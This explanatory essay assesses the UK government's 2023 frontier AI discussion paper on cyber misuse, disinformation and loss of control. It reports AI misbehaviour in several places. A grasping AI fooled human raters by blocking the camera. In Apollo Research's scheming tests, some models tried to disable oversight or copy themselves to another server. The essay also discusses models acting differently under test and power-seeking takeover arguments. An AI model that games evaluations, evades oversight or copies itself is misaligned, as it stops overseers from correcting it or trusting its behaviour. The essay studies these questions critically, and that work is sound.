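The closest case from 2025 was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* said that people supervised the operation, and The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that only some of the intrusions succeeded. The forecast was therefore correct on either reading of the deadline.

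In July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). The agent broke into a server, moved through the victim's network, encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote its own ransom note. Sysdig later said that a person had chosen the victim, set up the equipment and supplied stolen login details, Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

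The same month, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reported that this happened during security testing, so it was not misuse, but Hugging Face described it as driven by AI from end to end. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) added that their tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces.

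| Annex B's forecast to 2025 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers barriers for less skilled attackers | 95–100% | Supported, most strongly by cases from 2026 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | No documented case in time |
| Progress in AI slows | 25–35% | Did not happen |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Did not happen |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None given | Little evidence for it |

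A single outcome is weak evidence about whether 25–35% was the right probability for automated hacking. Hackers did not fully automate an attack in time, but that result is only 1.75 times as likely under a 30% forecast as under a 60% forecast (70% against 40%). It is more likely still under a 5% forecast. Even if hackers had succeeded, the annex's estimate could still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten.

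A better test would take many forecasts of the same strength and check whether about three in ten came true, but the annex has only two that use the word "unlikely". The attacks of 2026 don't count against the forecast because they fall outside its period. They do show how much the forecast depended on its date, which the discussion paper left out.

#### Attack and defence

The paper left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. It said defence might lag at first, because finding and fixing flaws with AI might require much more capable models than those of 2023.

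Such models now exist. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

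In this case defenders found the flaws first, and the danger came from the time website owners needed to install the fixes. Better models can find flaws faster, but they don't make every owner install fixes faster. Attackers can also use AI to respond to defences. Anthropic reported in September that Russian spies had AI agents monitor their malware and rebuild it whenever security software detected it. Hugging Face, which was defending against an intruder, also relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the attack. The paper was right to leave open the balance between attack and defence, although the reason it gave for a lag is now out of date.

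### Disinformation

The paper says AI could help people who deliberately spread false information by making their campaigns cheaper, producing fakes too realistic to detect, and tailoring messages to individuals. It also notes that disinformation written by people was already cheap, which weakens the point about cost. Propagandists may have more trouble getting people to read their text than paying for it.

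The discussion paper cited the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to show how realistic AI text had become. In one experiment from that paper, people tried to tell news articles by the largest model from articles by human journalists and were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The result was three years old by the time of the summit, and models have improved greatly since. It also measures only whether readers can recognise machine-written text, and readers who can't may still doubt what it says.

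The discussion paper said that tailored messages would be more persuasive, but its source was a news report about a public appearance by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested the idea in three experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Giving the model personal information about a participant increased its effect on their opinions by less than one percentage point on average.

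Other methods worked better. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but also more false ones. These results support another prediction in the paper, that AI systems could learn from past conversations to influence people better. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a propagandist first has to get people to do that.

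Studies of elections have found less disruption than the drafters feared. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2024) counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during the 2024 British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections. They found no evidence that these had changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

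Such counts leave out private messages and any slow loss of trust, so they can't rule out harm. Propagandists do use the tools. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Russian state media had used Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent journalism, including false claims about an election in Moldova.

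## How did it say control of AI could be lost, and how likely did it think that was?

The UK government's discussion paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI. They could hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. AI systems could also act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. The paper notes that these could combine, because a system that already runs a great deal would need to gain less additional influence before people lost control.

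They gave evidence for parts of each argument but no estimate of the chance that either would happen.

### Handing over decisions

People can hand control to AI without ill intent. Organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper than people or makes decisions at least as well, and their competitors feel pressure to follow. Users also trust it too much. The discussion paper cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers are always factually correct.

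Taking decisions back from AI then becomes difficult. If an electricity company let AI balance supply and demand, its engineers could easily go back to doing the work themselves in the first year. Ten years later, they might have retired without trained replacements, and the AI might have changed the network in ways that nobody fully understood. Managers who disliked some of its choices might keep it anyway, because switching it off could cause blackouts. The discussion paper compared this kind of problem with climate change, which many people recognise but struggle to stop.

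As evidence, the discussion paper said that organisations were "already deploying misaligned AI systems that are causing harm in unexpected ways". Its examples were recommendation algorithms that increased people's consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients or recommended the wrong prescriptions.

The paper uses "misaligned" in two senses, and faulty software fits only one of them. The glossary defines alignment as bringing a system's goals and behaviours into line with human values and intentions, so any serious error counts as misalignment. But in discussing AI that reduces human control, the paper uses "misaligned" for a system that pursues unintended goals. A program that misses a tumour has no goal of its own and does nothing to stop a hospital from correcting it. Carlsmith (2021) makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential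 Risk?*, which the paper cites. He wrote that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, whereas an agent with the wrong objectives might actively work against the people trying to stop it.

The discussion paper's sources mostly concern software that works badly. For the general claim, it cited *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper about AI products that fail to do what their makers promise. Its source on misdiagnosis is an article about how IBM oversold its Watson system to health care. Recommendation algorithms are a better example because they do pursue a goal, such as keeping people watching, although the company usually chose that goal.

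This distinction matters little for the handover argument, since people can come to depend on a system that is merely unreliable. A bigger problem is that the examples support only the argument's first step, that organisations adopt flawed AI. None involves an organisation that wanted to take back control and couldn't.

### AI that reduces human control

The argument that AI systems might themselves reduce human control rests on three premises:

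1. **Disposition.** Some system tends to act in ways that reduce human control, either because a bad actor told it to or because it has unintended goals.
2. **Capability.** The system can succeed even when people take countermeasures.
3. **Access.** People give it control over systems that matter, such as military or financial ones, or it gains that control itself. Without this, the loss of control would not be catastrophic.

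#### Disposition

A bad actor could give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. The paper's examples were terrorists and people who see advanced AI as humanity's natural successor.

The paper also argues that unintended goals could lead to a loss of control. Developers can't yet make sure that a system learns the goal they meant. In one experiment the paper cites, people trained an AI to grasp a ball by rating its attempts, and the AI learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to have succeeded. Many goals are easier to reach with money, computing power and freedom from interference, so a capable system that consistently pursues such a goal might resist control without anyone telling it to.

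The ball experiment supports only the first step, because the AI learned the wrong behaviour but did nothing to stop people from retraining it. The discussion paper relied on theoretical work by Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others for the step from wrong goals to seeking power. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading proofs don't establish this.

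#### Capability

The drafters thought the systems of 2023 had some relevant abilities, though not enough to pose a significant risk:

- **Manipulation.** In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion. In a later survey they agreed with that opinion considerably more. Models could also keep up a lie in simple deception games, and larger models lied more persuasively.
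- **Cyber offence.** An AI system that could break into computers might gain money, computing power or access to infrastructure.
- **Replication.** A system that could copy itself and keep running would be much harder to control. No system could do this, but AI agents had completed some of the tasks involved.

The writing study measured the influence of a model that researchers had set up to favour one side, so it is no evidence that models seek influence by themselves. The replication study also found many weaknesses in its agents. The discussion paper notes elsewhere that they were inconsistent at listing the BBC's top ten news stories and couldn't find out who had recently joined a company. People also weren't trying to stop these agents, and the capability premise is demanding because it assumes that people would be.

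#### Access

People could give AI systems this access by handing over decisions to them, which connects the paper's two arguments. Annex A adds a possibility that is not in the main paper. One company might gain such a lead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the models that do, and these then fail in unexpected ways. This could happen without any AI system seeking power.

The annex also lists abilities that would make a catastrophe more likely. One is situational awareness, which could lead a model to act differently in training and in use, so that testers miss its harmful tendencies. That would weaken one of the main countermeasures, since developers rely on tests to decide what is safe to release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a precondition of the argument about power-seeking.

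### "Many experts" on both sides

The discussion paper used standardised probability terms such as "highly likely" for misuse, but for loss of control it reported that "many experts" thought the likelihood very low and that "many experts" were concerned it was a real possibility. This wording doesn't show whether the experts divided evenly or nine to one.

There was a case for not giving a numerical probability, because analysts can base forecasts of cyberattacks on past ones but have no past AI takeovers to work from. The paper could still have reported how widely estimates varied and what the experts disagreed about.

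The paper's sources for the two sides are also very unequal. For the concerned experts, it names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners whom it calls the two most cited computer scientists of all time. It also quotes a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI.

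The paper cites one source for the sceptics' view, an opinion piece by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in *Scientific American*. It cites the piece twice, for the claim that many experts think the risk very unlikely and for doubts that anyone can assess such scenarios. The piece is a good source for a different claim in the same passage, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But an article by two people can't show how likely many experts think the risk is.

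Better sources were available for the view that AI poses no existential threat. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Harish Tayyar Madabushi named Yann LeCun and other scientists at Meta among those who hold it. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

The evidence for the concerned side is also incomplete, because the extinction statement gives no probability and doesn't mention loss of control. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1%, or who worried mainly about engineered diseases, could sign it.

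### What the surveys found

The discussion paper cites three surveys of machine learning researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents, on when human-level AI might arrive. In some of them, the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at more than 10%. These estimates are relevant to whether AI could become capable enough to escape human control, but they don't measure how likely it would be to escape.

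Only 20% of the people invited answered the first two surveys, and 17% answered the third. Such low response rates leave a lot of room for error, though they don't prove the results wrong. If half of those who answered the third survey held some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%. The teams behind the first two surveys checked whether respondents differed from the rest and found no significant bias, although they couldn't check every characteristic.

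The forecasts in Annex A of when AI would reach human level varied widely. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Experts consulted by officials gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Officials warned that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in it. They also argued that the date may matter less than it seems, because a system could be dangerous while still worse than people at many tasks.

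The paper also claimed that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect human-level AI within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. It cited an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) of people who study how computers process language. The survey doesn't support the claim. Respondents were not asked when human-level AI would arrive, and 58% agreed that it should be a significant priority for their field.

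In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents found this comparison too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates serious concern. But "plausible" can mean a very small chance, and the question covered any disastrous decision by AI, including a simple malfunction. The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

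### Carlsmith's estimate

The discussion paper cites Carlsmith's report but leaves out its estimate of the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

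| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
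| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. It depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80%, for example, would double it. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Critics distrust the method as well as the numbers. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low answer, since someone who gives each step 80% gets 51% with three steps and 26% with six. People may also fail to imagine what the earlier premises imply. To judge the fifth premise, they have to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Disaster might be more likely in that world than it looks today, or the damage might frighten governments into acting. A list of premises can also omit other ways of reaching the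 same result, such as a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident.

The AI researcher Nate Soares called this problem the "multi-stage fallacy". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he took a three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith still put the same three at about 5% combined, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. They disagreed about how AI would develop. Soares expected abilities to jump, so that one system might suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Carlsmith replied that technologies such as aeroplanes had improved gradually, and he gave more weight to rivals and defenders who would be improving their own AI.

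In a discussion of his *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the worry about multiple stages was real, but argued that failing to break a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. That is a good reason to keep the premises even if one distrusts the probability obtained by multiplying them. The premises show where Soares and Carlsmith disagree, which the phrase "many experts" hides.

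### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

Annex A comes closest to an official judgement. Officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat (human extinction or the collapse of society) from future frontier AI if it was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. They added that many experts considered this "highly unlikely".

These statements are compatible, but neither gives much idea of the probability. Evidence can fail to rule out a risk whether it is one in three or one in a million. "Highly unlikely" is ambiguous because the annex includes the probability yardstick, on which the phrase means 10–20%. Officials probably meant it in the everyday sense, since elsewhere in the annex they described the same experts as seeing a "very low likelihood". A reader who applied the yardstick would conclude that even the doubters saw at least a 10% chance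 of catastrophe, which is higher than Carlsmith's original estimate.

The wording soon reappeared in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), in the summary of a summit discussion on loss of control. The summary also records that existing models posed no existential risk, but that participants thought stronger action might be suitable in the near term, possibly including a pause in some kinds of development.

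### Research "regardless of likelihood"

The UK's 2023 frontier AI discussion paper concluded that the risks it described needed further research "regardless of likelihood". This is more sensibly read as saying that research is justified across the whole range of serious estimates. Taken literally, it is wrong, because nobody should spend money studying a danger that can't happen. Research costs little compared with a catastrophe, and it may also show which estimates are right. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone would mean about eight million deaths on average.

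But research on one risk takes people and money from others. In Annex A, officials wrote that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that human extinction was far less likely than job disruption. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds also thought existential risks were not imminent, but he wanted governments to start negotiating rules at once because international agreement takes a long time.

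The likelihood of losing control matters more when the proposed measures are more drastic. A government might fund a few laboratories whether it believes Carlsmith's estimate of 5% or Soares's of 77%, but it would be unlikely to make the same decision about a pause at both. The discussion paper's conclusion avoided this dispute by recommending something that almost nobody opposed.

### What has changed since 2023

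According to the UK government's summary, participants at the summit considered AI "relatively easily controlled" because it needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time and could do little in the real world. All of these limits have since weakened.

The evidence is strongest for the capability premise. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That doesn't show that an agent could finish such tasks while people tried to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to showing this, because an AI agent got into systems that the company was defending, although the company detected the attack. The break-in is also relevant to the access premise, because the agent gained access by breaking in.

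Evidence on the disposition premise is more mixed. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception and similar behaviour, gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers wanted something else. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), it reported that some models then tried to switch off oversight or copy themselves to another server. This goes further than the ball experiment because the models acted against the people in charge of them. But the researchers invented the situations, and in most of them they told the model to pursue its goal above all else.

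In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that experts still differ widely on how likely loss of control is. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it but were getting better at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision.
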